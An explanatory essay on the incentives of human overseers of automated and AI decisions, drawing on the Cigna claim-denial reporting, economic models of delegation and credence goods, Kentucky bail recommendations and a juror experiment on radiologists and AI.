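# Human overseers who gain from being consulted rather than from good outcomes

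## What does an overseer gain from being consulted?

Human oversight of automated decisions means that a person approves, rejects or corrects what a machine proposes. Hospitals, insurers, courts, banks and aircraft makers rely on it, and so do ordinary software users now that AI systems carry out long tasks by themselves. Much of the research asks whether people can catch a machine's errors. Whether they have a reason to is a separate question. People often earn a fee, hold a job, avoid blame or keep some influence because they check decisions, and they can get these rewards whether or not their checks improve anything.

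Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, are an example. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so Cigna employs doctors, called medical directors, to do this. The news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, obtained internal records of these reviews. An algorithm compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it, and medical directors signed the resulting refusals in batches. Over two months of 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Every month they received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared such cases. One patient appealed the refusal of a $350 vitamin D test. An outside reviewer found the test medically necessary and Cigna eventually paid, but the original refusal had already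 been included in the monthly count.

Cigna called this account "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. No court has settled the matter. In spring 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a class action go forward, including a claim that Cigna breached its duties to plan members by not having a doctor judge the need for care, Courthouse News reported. The same order dismissed the claims for denied benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The two sides were still taking depositions when they filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) on 24 August, and the trial was set for November 2027.

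According to the records, a medical director holds a salaried post that exists largely because the law requires a doctor's review, and the director's speed is measured. ProPublica did not report that the director's pay rose with the number of refusals.

### The parties and what they do

An overseer is a person whose job is to approve, reject or correct what an automated system or another worker proposes. The principal is the person or organisation for whom the work is done and who bears its results. At Cigna, the medical director is clearly the overseer. The principal is harder to identify. The insurer employs the doctor, but federal law on workplace benefit plans also gives those who run a plan duties towards its members. The lawsuit is partly about whether Cigna met those duties.

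An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks itself, such as booking a trip or writing and testing a program. AI agents commonly stop to ask their users for approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that this blurs the line between user and overseer. The user's incentives depend a good deal on whether they are also the principal. A traveller who approves her own AI agent's bookings is both overseer and principal, so she bears the consequences of her own carelessness. An employee who approves an AI agent's changes to a company's software is only the overseer, and the company bears most of the harm from a bad approval.

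In a consultation, the system or worker stops and asks the overseer, who sometimes has little to decide. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) make this precise in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* using the "oracle machine" from computability theory, a theoretical computer that pauses at certain points, sends a question to an outside source (in their case the human) and continues with the answer. A pause is a "real query" only if the computation can branch there and the branches do not all have the same set of possible outputs. The power to halt the machine does not count as a branch. If the human never gets a real query and can only let the process run or stop it, Chiodo and colleagues call the arrangement "trivial monitoring". A driver who can only accept or reject a single proposed route is doing trivial monitoring, while a driver who picks one of several routes answers one real query. Trivial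 monitoring can still prevent harm. A consultation can involve a fee or a signature whether or not it includes a real query.

Deferral means handing a decision to someone else, in either direction. A diagnostic program defers to a radiologist when it sends her a scan it cannot classify, and she defers to the program when she accepts its reading. Review is the checking an overseer does once consulted, and an override is a decision against the system's recommendation. Rubber-stamping is approval without a check that could find an error. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, similarly distinguishes "ceremonial" review, which is formal sign-off, from "substantive" review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and reasoning.

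A consultation benefit is whatever an overseer gains from being asked, regardless of how the decision turns out. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose measuring oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. An overseer can do well on one measure and badly on the other, and in many jobs only the consultation benefit affects the overseer's own life.

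### Four kinds of consultation benefit

The simplest gain is a fee for each check. Some American states require nurse practitioners (nurses with a graduate degree) to have a collaborating doctor, and some of these doctors charge for each patient chart they review. *NP Collaborative Practice Agreements*, a guide from the staffing company DirectShifts, recommends a flat monthly fee instead and warns that payment per chart misaligns incentives. A flat fee removes the reward for reviewing more charts, but it pays the same for a careful reading as for a glance.

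Some overseers also gain a job that exists because someone requires the check. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine purposes that a human in an automated process may serve. One is the "warm body" role, in which the human is there to preserve human employment. Someone in that role fulfils it by being present, whether or not the decisions get better.

Liability cover is protection from blame or lawsuits that comes from having followed a recommendation or obtained a signature. A doctor who follows a program's advice and turns out to be wrong can point to the advice, whereas a doctor who overrode it has to defend a personal judgement. The cover can also protect the person who asks. A junior engineer who gets a manager's signature on a risky change can share the blame with the manager.

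The last kind of gain is status or influence. A department head who must approve every purchase has a say in every project, and would lose it if small purchases went through automatically. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) mentions a more troubling version, in which an overseer in a badly designed job overrides outputs to feel "needed".

None of this implies bad faith. Somebody has to pay overseers, and a person can value a salary and still do careful work. A check can also be worthwhile even if it leaves accuracy unchanged. Crootof and colleagues list other purposes, such as giving reasons to the people a decision affects, respecting their dignity, and slowing down a process that moves too fast. These purposes benefit people other than the overseer. The overseer's own benefit from being consulted becomes a problem when it is the main reason the check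 is kept.

### Gains and losses for the overseer, the employer and the maker

Being consulted can also harm the overseer, who may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship and ten sailors died. The crew had lost track of which station was steering, partly because the display showed it in very small type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, while nobody responsible for developing or deploying the navigation system faced any known consequences, as Crootof and colleagues recount. A rational overseer weighs the risk of such blame against the fee or salary, and may prefer not to be consulted.

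The employer's gain is separate from the overseer's. Former Cigna executives told ProPublica that an ordinary medical refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it had been cheaper to pay small claims. Signing refusals in batches made them cheaper to process. When the company considered adding one nerve test to the list in 2014, officials estimated it would refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million. The medical directors would have to sign the additional refusals.

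The maker of a system may gain from the overseer's presence without employing the overseer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that oversight rules make vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm their algorithms do, because the rules assume that overseers check effectively, which the evidence does not support. Liability law can have the opposite effect. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) explain that under American law a principal who fails to take reasonable care in monitoring an AI agent may be liable for "negligent supervision", while the provider may face a product liability claim over the same accident. Contracts can then shift the cost between them. A rule that protects the overseer may therefore expose the employer to liability, and more than one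 party usually benefits from having a human in the loop.

### Cannot tell, does not notice, does not gain

Michigan's unemployment insurance agency once used a program called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of those accusations were wrong. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44 per cent were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so we can't tell exactly how much the reviewers helped. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination. But accusations were often wrong even with a reviewer, and we can't tell why from the error rate alone.

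The reviewers may have been unable to tell a false accusation from a true one, because they lacked training or the file lacked the facts. They may have been able to tell but failed to notice, because of fatigue or automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily through inattention or too much trust. Or they may have had doubts but nothing to gain from raising them. In all three cases, the record would show a wrong accusation and an approval. The remedies differ, because training doesn't help overseers who already know better, and offering them a bonus doesn't help if they lack the facts.

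Sterz and colleagues sort these problems more formally. On their account, an overseer is effective only if they have causal power (an available action would avert the risk), epistemic access (they know enough about the situation), self-control (they can stay attentive and follow through) and fitting intentions (they want to reduce the risk). Lack of skill or information is a failure of epistemic access. Tiredness undermines self-control and often epistemic access too. Bad incentives undermine fitting intentions. There is also the overseer whose objections change nothing, who lacks causal power, and neither pay nor training will fix that.

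The law covers some of these conditions more fully than others. The European Union's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to understand the system, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. Sterz and colleagues found little in the Act that corresponds to fitting intentions, though they note that its penalties encourage compliance. The main group of these duties will not apply until 2 December 2027, after a sixteen-month postponement described in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026).

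Identifying the cause requires changing one factor while holding the others constant. A test of incentives keeps the same people, cases and screen, and changes only the pay or the liability. If performance changes, the overseers had ability they were not using, and lack of skill cannot be the whole explanation. Changing only the training or the information in the file tests for skill. Changing only the length of the shift, or showing the machine's answer after the overseer has formed a view, tests for attention and automation bias.

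Experiments with pay have had mixed results. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experiment with 180 people, new incentive schemes reduced overreliance on AI advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with money at stake were more likely to override AI advice and were more accurate when they had that advice. But in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy neither raised overall accuracy significantly nor reduced overreliance. This null result is hard to interpret because the bonus may have been too small, or the raters may already have been doing their best.

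An improvement under higher pay does not prove that anyone was shirking, because attention partly follows reward. When a system is nearly always right, a busy person can reasonably look elsewhere, and a large enough bonus will bring some of that attention back. The pattern of errors is better evidence of the cause. Fatigue should produce more mistakes late in a shift or after many cases, regardless of who would be blamed for them. An incentive problem should produce more of whichever error has milder consequences for the overseer, and this bias should reverse if the liability rule reverses.

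The causes also reinforce one another. An overseer with a reason to approve quickly gets less practice at finding faults, and Mitchell and colleagues review evidence that such skills fade with extended use of automation. After a few years, an overseer who at first only lacked the incentive to find faults may have become unable to find them, and changing their pay alone would no longer be enough.

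### Three distortions to look for

If the benefits of being consulted influence how oversight runs, one effect should be too many consultations. An overseer who is paid for each case they check, or whose job depends on the number of checks, has a reason to defend the rule that requires these checks even after the system has become reliable. The principal then bears the extra fees and delay. People who want an overseer's signature for their own protection will request still more checks.

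Another effect would be too little review. An overseer who is rewarded for signing off loses time by examining a case longer, and the errors this might catch usually harm someone else. Too many consultations make the problem worse, because users who face a long run of requests from an AI agent develop what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely at what they approve.

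The remaining distortion is that overseers tend to favour whichever decision is easiest to defend. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseers who must file a report each time they override the system, and who may let a doubtful output stand if they expect to have no good explanation for overriding it. Conversely, an overseer who would be blamed for a missed danger but not for a needless delay has a reason to refuse or to order one more test even when the system's recommendation is sound.

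None of these can be inferred from a count alone. Approvals may be fast because the cases are easy, and consultations may be frequent because the system needs the help. It also matters who decides when the system stops and asks. Cigna's medical directors received tens of thousands of cases a month because of a list the company drew up, not by their own choice, and the company had its own reasons to want their signatures.

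## What does economic theory predict about such overseers?

Too many consultations and too little review can both follow from one overseer's ordinary self-interest. An invented example with round numbers shows how.

Suppose an AI agent pays a company's suppliers and makes a mistake on 1 per cent of its tasks. Each mistake costs the company, which is the principal, $10,000, so the expected loss is $100 per task. The agent can consult an overseer before it pays. Each consultation costs the company $80: a $30 fee for the overseer and $50 in delay and administration. A careful review catches half the mistakes and saves $50 on average, while a glance catches a tenth and saves $10. Both cost more than they save, so the company would do best if the agent never asked.

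The overseer's costs and benefits are different. They earn $30 per consultation, and the effort costs them $5 for a glance or $25 for a careful review. They also bear 10 per cent of the losses they fail to prevent, perhaps through a smaller bonus.

| | Fee | Effort | Overseer's share of missed losses | Left for the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No consultation | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Glance | $30 | $5 | $9 | $16 |
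| Careful review | $30 | $25 | $5 | $0 |

The fee makes the overseer want to be consulted but does not affect how carefully they review, so their review is cursory.

Careful review takes $20 more effort than a glance and prevents $40 more in losses, so the overseer gains from it only if they bear more than half of the losses. At that share, they also expect to lose $25 on errors that careful review misses. Their effort comes to another $25, so they need a fee of at least $50 to accept the role. The company would then pay the $50 fee, $50 for delay and administration, and $25 for its half of the remaining losses. The total is $125, compared with $100 with no check, so the check wouldn't be worth having even if better incentives made this overseer careful.

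At an error rate of 2 per cent, careful review would save $100, more than the $80 it costs. But an overseer who bears 10 per cent of the losses still prefers a glance, because they gain $7 by glancing and would lose $5 by reviewing carefully. Because of these incentives, the company gets a glance that saves it only $20, and the check costs more than it saves.

### Why care costs more as errors become rarer

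If the AI agent improves until it errs on only 0.5 per cent of tasks, careful review prevents $20 more in losses than a glance does, and the overseer would have to bear the whole loss to find the extra effort worthwhile. Few employees could accept that. An employer that cannot fine people can instead pay a bonus for each task that turns out right, but the bonus must be far larger than the value of the extra effort. At the original error rate of 1 per cent, careful review raises the chance of a right result by only 0.4 percentage points over a glance, so it takes a bonus of $5,000 per task to justify $20 of effort. The company would pay that bonus nearly every time, because nearly every task turns out right even without careful review. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the bonus would have to be $50,000.

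Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version of this in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, building on work by Bastani and Cachon. They assume that the employer cannot observe effort and that pay cannot be negative. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Other formulas may slow this growth, but as long as pay depends only on accuracy, the required pay still grows without limit as p approaches zero. The one solution the proof leaves open is for the employer to plant errors of its own.

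Checking can decline abruptly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result, and an employer with different stakes in success and failure. Because the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work handed over, the best choice is nearly always all or nothing. A tiny difference in the ability to spot errors can therefore tip a worker from doing the job by hand to delegating it, or from checking the AI's output to accepting it unread. Workers who are bad at spotting errors gain less from checking, so they rationally do less of it. These results do not require automation bias.

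### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects that look alike at first. Some would turn out very badly, so neither wants to pick blindly. Each can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth, and more effort makes them more likely to find out. A superior who finds out picks the project she prefers. A superior who doesn't will approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, since it is probably decent for her too, and the subordinate then has real authority even though she keeps formal authority.

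In this model, rubber-stamping is a sensible response to ignorance. It becomes more common when the superior has too many decisions to study or too little time before each one. An overseer who gets hundreds of requests a day from an AI agent is in much the same position. The formal right to approve can still protect the superior if one of the possible projects would harm her. She can withhold approval until the subordinate shows that the proposed project isn't the harmful one, provided she can verify the evidence.

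Closer supervision also has a cost. The subordinate works up to the point where

(1 − E)b = g′(e).

Here E is the probability that the superior is informed, b is what the subordinate gains from their favourite project, e is the subordinate's effort, and g′(e) is the added burden of a little more effort. The more often the superior knows enough to overrule, the less the subordinate gains by investigating. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with ordinary monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement or cheating on taxes, and more checking improves behaviour. Extra supervision is therefore more likely to backfire when the job is to find a good option than when it is to avoid known wrongs.

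### Who should have the final word?

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt this model by giving the principal an AI that investigates for her. They ask whether the AI or a human employee should make the final decision. The human could be a hiring manager who sees a program's recommendation and can also study the applicants herself.

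The principal and the human want somewhat different things. The principal's favourite project gives the principal a payoff of B and the human βb. The human's favourite gives the human b and the principal αB. The numbers α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure congruence, the share of its best payoff that each side gets from the other's favourite project. If α is 0.8, the principal gets 80 per cent of B from the human's favourite project.

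The principal first decides who has the final word. The human then chooses an effort e, which is also the probability that they learn what the projects are worth. This effort lowers the human's payoff by g(e). The AI learns the same thing with probability E, its reliability, and always recommends the principal's favourite. Whoever lacks the final word reports what they know, and the other chooses.

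A human with the final word picks their own favourite if they are informed and otherwise takes the AI's suggestion. Learning the answer gets them b instead of the Eβb they could expect from the AI, so they work until

(1 − Eβ)b = g′(e).

If the AI has the final word, the human's knowledge matters only when the AI has found nothing, so they work until

(1 − E)b = g′(e).

Because β is at most 1, the left side of the first equation is at least as large as the left side of the second, so people work at least as hard when the decision is theirs. A more reliable AI reduces their effort in both cases. Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

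The table below shows the results for α = 0.8, β = 0.5, b = 1 and an effort cost of e²/2, which makes effort equal to the left side of each equation. For example, with E = 0.6 and the human in charge, effort is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The principal gets 0.8 when the human is informed and 0.6 on average when the human is not, for an overall average of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74.

| AI reliability (E) | Who decides | Human effort (e) | Principal's payoff, in units of B |
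|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Human | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | Human | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | AI | 0.40 | 0.728 |
| 0.9 | Human | 0.55 | 0.845 |
| 0.9 | AI | 0.10 | 0.908 |

An AI that finds the best project 60 per cent of the time leaves this principal worse off than no AI, whoever decides, because the human's reduced effort loses more than the AI adds. With these numbers, the principal does best without an AI until E reaches 0.75, and with the AI in charge from then on. (Athey and colleagues also give a shortcut for effort costs of this kind that would put the AI in charge even at 0.6, but it doesn't follow from their two effort equations, which the table uses.) The exact figures shouldn't be taken too seriously, because they assume that a human without an AI always works hard enough to find the answer, which makes the first row look better than it should.

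The paper sorts AI systems into four types, according to who should decide and whether the principal wants the AI to be as good as possible:

- **Replacement AI** is reliable enough to have the final word, and the principal wants it better still.
- **Unreliable AI** also has the final word, but the principal deliberately keeps it less reliable than it could be, so that the human keeps working for the cases it misses.
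- **Augmentation AI** advises a human who decides. It suits a well-aligned human whose effort hardly drops as the AI improves, so improvements are welcome.
- **Antagonistic AI** also advises a human who decides, but its recommendations are ones the human dislikes. The human works harder to avoid having to fall back on them.

In an interview for Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020), Athey gave an example of the last type. A manager who prefers to hire people like herself gets an unbiased AI and starts reading every application so she can argue for her favourites. She works harder, but the firm gets no closer to unbiased hiring.

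### Adding a benefit from being asked

The human in this model already has a reason to keep the final decision. With E = 0.9, their payoff after effort is about 0.60 if they decide and 0.455 if the AI does, while the principal would gain by letting the AI decide. But the human benefits from deciding only because they get their favourite project more often. Nobody is rewarded just for being consulted, either in this model or in the off-switch game, a well-known model of whether a machine should let a person turn it off.

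Suppose the human receives a fixed benefit f, like the $30 fee, whenever the decision is theirs. Because f doesn't depend on how hard they work, it drops out of the effort equation, and they work exactly as hard as they would without it. But their gain from staying in charge rises by the full f, so they have more reason to keep the role.

The benefit does more harm if the overseer also influences how often consultations happen. Economists have studied this problem for half a century in markets for repairs and medical care. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) introduced the idea of a credence good, a service whose seller knows better than the buyer how much of it the buyer needs. For example, the mechanic who finds a fault in a car also sells the repair, and a customer whose car runs again can't tell whether a cheaper repair would have fixed it.

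Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish three ways the seller can take advantage of the customer. Overtreatment means providing an expensive service when a cheap one would do, undertreatment means providing a cheap one that isn't enough, and overcharging means billing for more than the seller provided. Overseers can do all three. An overseer overtreats a company by advising it to have every payment checked when a sample would do. One who glances at a payment that needed study undertreats the company, and also overcharges it if it paid for careful review.

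The kind of abuse to expect depends on what the buyer can observe. If nobody can inspect a mechanic's work, he has no reason to fit an unnecessary engine, because it is cheaper to do a small repair and bill for a large one. If the customer asks to see the old parts, the mechanic can no longer overcharge in this way, but he is tempted to do unnecessary repairs. Similarly, if a company logs how long its overseers spend on each file, they may stop billing for reviews they never did and start recommending more reviews.

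Dulleck and Kerschbamer also show that a market can keep selfish experts honest on its own if three conditions hold. Customers must be alike, it must be impractical to get the diagnosis from one expert and the treatment from another, and customers must either be able to verify what the expert did or have legal protection against getting too little. If customers can verify the service, competition leads experts to earn the same margin on every service, so they have no reason to recommend the wrong one. The company in the example would have to pay $16 more for a careful review than for a glance to make the overseer indifferent between them, and it can't do that if it can't tell the two apart. Legal protection against too little review is also weak, because most skimped reviews do no damage that anyone would notice.

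Field experiments have found plenty of the behaviour this theory describes. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews one in which a patient who needed no dental work visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. Computer repair shops in Austria charged over 80 per cent more when they heard an insurer would pay. The shops' response is more worrying for oversight inside organisations, where those who request a check and those who carry it out are often both spending someone else's money.

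### Telling the supervisor what they expect

Some overseers have supervisors who judge their work, which can distort the overseers' reports even when they work hard. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, considers a firm that must rely on a supervisor's subjective opinion to judge a worker's performance. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the mechanism with a boss who wants to know some number, such as the best setting for a machine, and has a rough estimate of it. A worker can find a better estimate with effort. But if nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only reward the worker for coming close to the boss's own estimate. The worker then has an incentive to find out what the boss thinks and report something closer to that.

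Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up such incentive pay and accept less effort to get honest reports. Ewerhart and Schmitz reply in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (2000) that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. A critic on Overcoming Bias objects that a boss in Prendergast's model should hide their opinion until the worker has reported, whereas real bosses surrounded by yes-men usually make their views plain. The critic suggests that bosses want visible agreement because their own superiors judge them by it.

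The same logic applies to an overseer whose employer measures quality by how often they agree with the AI, or with a senior colleague who has seen the AI's answer. If the screen shows the AI's answer first, the overseer can score perfectly by repeating it without opening the file.

### What can be tested

The effect of fees is the easiest prediction to test. Raising a flat fee per consultation should make overseers want more consultations without changing how careful they are, while raising their share of the losses should make them more careful. An experiment could also let some overseers set the rule for when the AI agent stops and asks, and impose the rule on others. If the theory is right about fees, the first group should choose rules that lead to more consultations as the fee rises. Comparing overseers who know their supervisor's opinion before reporting with overseers who don't would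 test Prendergast's mechanism. Predictions that depend on the congruence numbers α and β are harder to test, because nobody observes these numbers directly and values chosen after the fact could explain many different levels of effort.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* directly tested the prediction that a better AI makes people work less. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 résumés each for mathematical ability, which he could check against real test scores. He gave them AI recommendations of randomly varied quality, or none, and told them which kind they had. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, and judged less accurately, than those with the worse one.

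The result on effort is more convincing than the result on accuracy. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's figures that recruiters were right about 72 per cent of the time without AI, 75 per cent with the worse AI and 74 per cent with the better one. He doubts that such a small difference between the two AI groups would replicate. He also points out that the better AI was right 85 per cent of the time, so recruiters who simply followed it would have been more accurate than any of the three groups. In a task like this, keeping the human alert is the wrong goal. In the model of Athey and colleagues, too, it is better to put the AI in charge once it is reliable enough.

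### Ethics and reputation

The main objection to all these models is that real overseers aren't so selfish. Professional ethics and concern for reputation can outweigh a fee. The dentists are evidence of this, since 130 of the 180 told the patient that no treatment was needed, although treatment would have earned them money. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe laboratory studies in which doctors and medical students gave up income to benefit patients, and medical students did so more than other students. In another large experiment, a market with neither verification nor liability worked better than the theory of selfish sellers predicted.

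In the $10,000 example, an overseer needs only moderate concern for the company to choose careful review over a glance. It is enough to mind each dollar the company loses as much as losing 45 cents of their own money. The same overseer would tell the company to stop asking, because each consultation costs the company more than it saves. An overseer's willingness to recommend fewer checks may therefore be a better sign of their motives than diligence in the checks they do.

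Honest experts don't necessarily restrain dishonest ones. In a model by Fong and colleagues, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, customers who know that some experts are honest become more willing to accept expensive advice, and dishonest experts exploit that trust.

Reputation depends on someone eventually finding out who was careful, which takes a long time when errors are rare. After 100 tasks at a 1 per cent error rate, an overseer who reviews carefully has about a 61 per cent chance of having missed no errors, compared with about 40 per cent for one who only glances.

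## Does fear of blame change how people judge a machine's advice?

A judge who releases someone before trial will be visibly wrong if the person commits another crime or fails to appear in court. If the judge keeps the person in jail, nobody will learn whether release would have been safe. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that the same problem arises when a bank employee refuses a loan, since nobody learns whether it would have been repaid. An overseer who worries about blame therefore has a reason to choose the harsher option, whatever they believe about the case. A machine's recommendation can change this, because the overseer can point to it if things go wrong.

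### Bail in Kentucky

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied a law that gave judges recommendations about defendants. Judges could already ask for these defendants' risk levels before the law. In Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge within a day of an arrest and describes the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge decides on bail in a few minutes. The judge can demand money for release or set what Albright calls lenient bail, which requires none. From March 2011, the officers used a checklist that gave points for things such as a pending case or a missed court date. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges could hear the risk level but not the number of points.

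In June 2011 a new state law recommended lenient bail for all low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the checklist. Judges who disagreed only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk". The legislature was asking for much more leniency than judges had been showing, since about 90 per cent of cases were low or moderate risk but only about a third of all cases had ended in lenient bail.

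If recommendations matter only because they carry information, this one should have changed nothing, since it followed automatically from a risk level the judge could already hear. If they also reduce the blame for a bad outcome, lenient bail should have become more common wherever the recommendation applied. In Albright's model, a judge demands money when

P(misconduct) × B > P(detention) × D.

B is the blame the judge expects if a defendant on lenient bail commits a crime or fails to appear, and D is the burden on the judge of having someone detained. Suppose the chance of misconduct is 10 per cent and B is 10, so the expected blame from lenient bail is 1. If demanding money leads to detention half the time and D is 1, the expected burden of the harsher choice is only 0.5, so the judge demands money. If a recommendation shifts some of the blame to the legislature and B falls to 4, the expected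 blame falls to 0.4 and the judge chooses lenient bail, although the judge's estimate of the defendant's risk is still 10 per cent.

Albright tested this in two ways, using about 131,000 cases and leaving out offences for which the same law told police to stop making arrests. One method compares the change in the low- and moderate-risk groups with the change in the high-risk group, to rule out anything that affected all defendants alike. Lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points, from a base of 31 per cent, in the groups with a recommendation, and the high-risk group had no similar rise.

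The other method compares only defendants just below and just above the cut-off. Defendants with 13 points are much like those with 14, but only those with 13 got the recommendation. They were also labelled "moderate" instead of "high", and this already made a difference before the law, when lenient bail was 6.5 percentage points more common just below the cut-off than just above it. Afterwards the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The law therefore added 6.2 percentage points, about 40 per cent of the 16 per cent rate among defendants with 14 points.

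Both results could be too high, because the law also obliged judges to consider the risk level, and some had previously ignored it. To find out how many, Albright turned to the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The label shifted lenient bail by 7.9 points there before the law and by 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had been using risk levels in about 80 per cent of cases. Allowing for the remaining 20 per cent leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation itself. Near the cut-off, then, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. (This range describes defendants near the cut-off only, so it is not a share of the 50 per cent rise among all low- and moderate-risk defendants.)

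Albright also looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk points. Judges hardly need a label to see that such people are low-risk, yet lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent. Liability cover explains this rise more easily than new information does. Albright told McKay that the legislature may now take some of the blame for a lenient choice. Albright also quotes a report that, after a bail reform in New York, judges there routinely said in court that the law had forced them to release people.

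Still, nobody measured blame in Kentucky. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes, because it changed their idea of a normal decision, or because they didn't want to bother giving a reason. Any of these would make lenient bail more common, even in obvious cases. The pre-law data also cover less than three months. Albright measured bail decisions but not what defendants did afterwards, so we can't tell from the study whether the extra leniency was wise.

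### Elections and overrides

A better test would vary judges' fear of blame while keeping the algorithm the same, and elections come close to doing this. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election in competitive partisan races were much more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Lack of skill is a poor explanation for this pattern because judges' skill is unlikely to change so briefly around an election.

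But detaining people before an election can make a judge look tough with or without an algorithm, and the election study can't separate that motive from the protection from blame that the algorithm provides. The Kentucky evidence is more informative because the recommendation there pushed judges towards leniency, which fear of blame normally discourages.

Whether it is bad for judges to follow an algorithm out of caution depends on how good their own judgement is. In an earlier study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined judges' overrides of an algorithm in a large mid-Atlantic city. A detained defendant has no chance to misbehave, so a wrong detention never shows up in the data. Cases there reach judges more or less at random, so they could use the defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how those detained by strict judges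 would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that judges would not count as inaccurate just for preferring to release more people.

Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than chance. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it didn't have. In a survey, these judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

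A fear of overriding the algorithm might well have made most of these judges more accurate, though it would have wasted what the best tenth knew. Protection from liability does not always harm the principal, here the public, but it gives good and bad judges the same reason to defer to the algorithm.

The study also found that weaker judges became much more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. This did not detectably improve their results. Angelova and colleagues think these judges overreact to vivid events. Albright notes that fear of blame could also explain the change, if a violent arrest leads the public to scrutinise lenient judges more closely.

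### What jurors think of a radiologist who disagrees

Doctors face blame from juries as well as from the public. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher, and colleagues tested how an AI's reading of a scan affects a jury's view of the radiologist. Their experiment appeared in the journal NEJM AI in 2025, and Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes it. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly gave them one of five versions, which differed in what they said about AI. These are some of the results for the brain bleed:

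| What participants read | Share siding against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, with its rate of wrong all-clears disclosed | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, so the information about the AI changed people's verdicts. With roughly 260 readers per version, the six-point gap between the first two rows could be chance, but the jump to nearly 75 per cent is too big for that. The experiment is therefore better evidence that jurors punish radiologists for disagreeing with a correct AI than that they forgive them for agreeing with a wrong one, at least when jurors don't know how often the AI errs. Bernstein says that once people learned that the AI makes mistakes, they had more sympathy for radiologists who contradicted it.

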